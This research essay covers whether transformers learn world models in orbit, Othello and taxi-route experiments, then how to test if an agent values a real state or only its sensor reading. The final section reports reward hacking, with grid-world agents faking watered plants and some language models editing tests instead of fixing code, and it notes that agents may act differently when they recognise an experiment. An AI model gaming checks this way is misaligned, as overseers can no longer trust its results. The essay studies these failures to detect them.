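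In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which follows directly from the masses and distances. Its force predictions were poor, and a search for the formula that best described them gave a different answer for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on a mass but not on distance. When a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities went through the same procedure, the search found Newton's law all five times.

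They also ran a more general version of this test, the inductive bias probe. The tester trains the network briefly on many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state, then checks whether its guesses on new inputs also depend only on the state. Networks trained on Othello did badly. They seemed to group together boards with the same legal next moves. When one network had to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the correct set of legal next moves.

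In these Othello experiments, earlier training on game moves did help the transformer with a new task, raising its accuracy at saying which player had more discs from 75 to 96 percent. However, its scores on the inductive bias probe were no better than those of an untrained transformer. Doing well on the probe requires more than having information about the state, because the probe measures how a network tends to extend a small amount of data.

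### Where the failures came from

Researchers have since re-examined both of the main failures. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the taxi network trained on random walks. They could decode 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the turn that would finish the trip from there in 93 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent when they inserted random intersections.

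The network's errors came from losing track of the taxi's location on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When a trip is already long but still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can take over. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The score on the test of whether the network allows the same continuations from the same place rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In a sample of 146 pairs of routes from that test, the network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed.

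This is convincing evidence against the earlier conclusion about that network, but not about the other two, which were trained on shortest routes. In those networks, Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7 and 17.1 percent of the intersections to the same standard. The higher figures in the table come from a different probe and are averages over examples, so busy intersections count for more. Shortest routes rarely include what happens after a wrong turn. The training target mattered less than the routes, though a network trained to predict its own next latent state as well as turns encoded the streets better than one trained to predict only turns.

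A model can group states by their legal moves and still have a full map. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar activation patterns, so a model that confused two of them usually still made a legal turn.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure in the planetary case to the format of the data. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more related than any other two. The network only partly learned which positions were close together, and it could not have worked out gravity without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simplified version of the problem with ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up.

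What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they received. When a transformer received only the last two, which are enough to apply Newton's laws over a short time step, a probe decoded the forces with an R² of 0.999. When one received 100, the R² for the forces was about 0.9, but the shape of the orbit's ellipse could be decoded with an R² of 0.998. The transformer with 100 positions had learned something closer to Kepler's geometry than to Newton's mechanics, and its long-range predictions were better.

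An ellipse and a position along it are enough to predict a single planet's orbit, so a network may still have learned a state even if we fail to find Newton's forces in it. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they haven't shown that either network would extend Newton's law to new tasks, a test that Vafa's network failed.

Evidence about the strongest current models is limited, partly because outsiders can't inspect their activations. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and a few force values without saying what the values represented, and the models mostly filled in the rest badly. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced those three. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had recent language models write their world models as programs, which anyone can read. For a set of games with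 known rules, 134 of 135 programs ran properly, but only 28 matched the reference structure exactly, usually because the models added structure that the reference lacked. An exact match is a demanding standard, since a program can contain an extra variable and still predict correctly, as S does. A program that a model writes on request may also differ from whatever the model uses internally.

### Testing whether an agent values the state or the reading

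None of these tests shows what an agent wants. An Othello player trying to lose needs to know the board just as well as one trying to win, and an accurate model of a lamp and its sensor is useful both for repairing the lamp and for fooling the sensor. The taxi network uses partly separate mechanisms for the map and the direction of travel. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the signal for the direction of the destination, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. When they fixed the signal to point north or south, the taxi went that way using the same map.

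To test an agent's values, the experimenter has to give it a choice between improving the state and improving only the reading of that state. In one simple grid-world experiment, the agent earns reward for plants that appear watered, and entering one square makes every plant appear watered to the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learners go to that square and let the plants dry out. In programming tasks where language models could edit the tests that check their work, some models changed the tests instead of fixing the program.

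The grid-world result is unsurprising because the designers trained those agents on the sensor's reading. A more informative test would be to train an agent where the lamp's state and the sensor's reading always agree, then test it where they differ. Training can't distinguish an agent that values the lamp from one that values the reading, for much the same reason that it can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that imitates human judges.

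Suppose such an agent must then choose between repairing lamp A, which works with probability p, and shining a torch at its sensor. If the agent gives weight w to the lamp and 1 − w to the reading, repair is worth p and the torch is worth 1 − w. An experimenter can lower p until the agent switches to the torch. A switch at p = 0.4 suggests that w is about 0.6.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows what each action does. An agent that wants the lamp lit may choose the torch because it thinks the torch will relight the lamp, so the experimenter needs the earlier tests to check that the agent represents the lamp and the reading separately. The agent must also not expect an inspection. If it expects someone to check the lamp later and penalise a fake reading, it has a reason to make the repair even if it cares only about its future readings or rewards. A capable agent may also recognise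 the experiment and behave differently outside it.

Lamp B would make a cleaner test, because the experimenter can look behind the wall even though the agent can't. The experimenter would have to give the agent a reliable belief about how the switch affects B. If the agent then gives up some of its readings to keep B lit, without expecting a reward, it can't be acting for the sake of anything its sensor will show.
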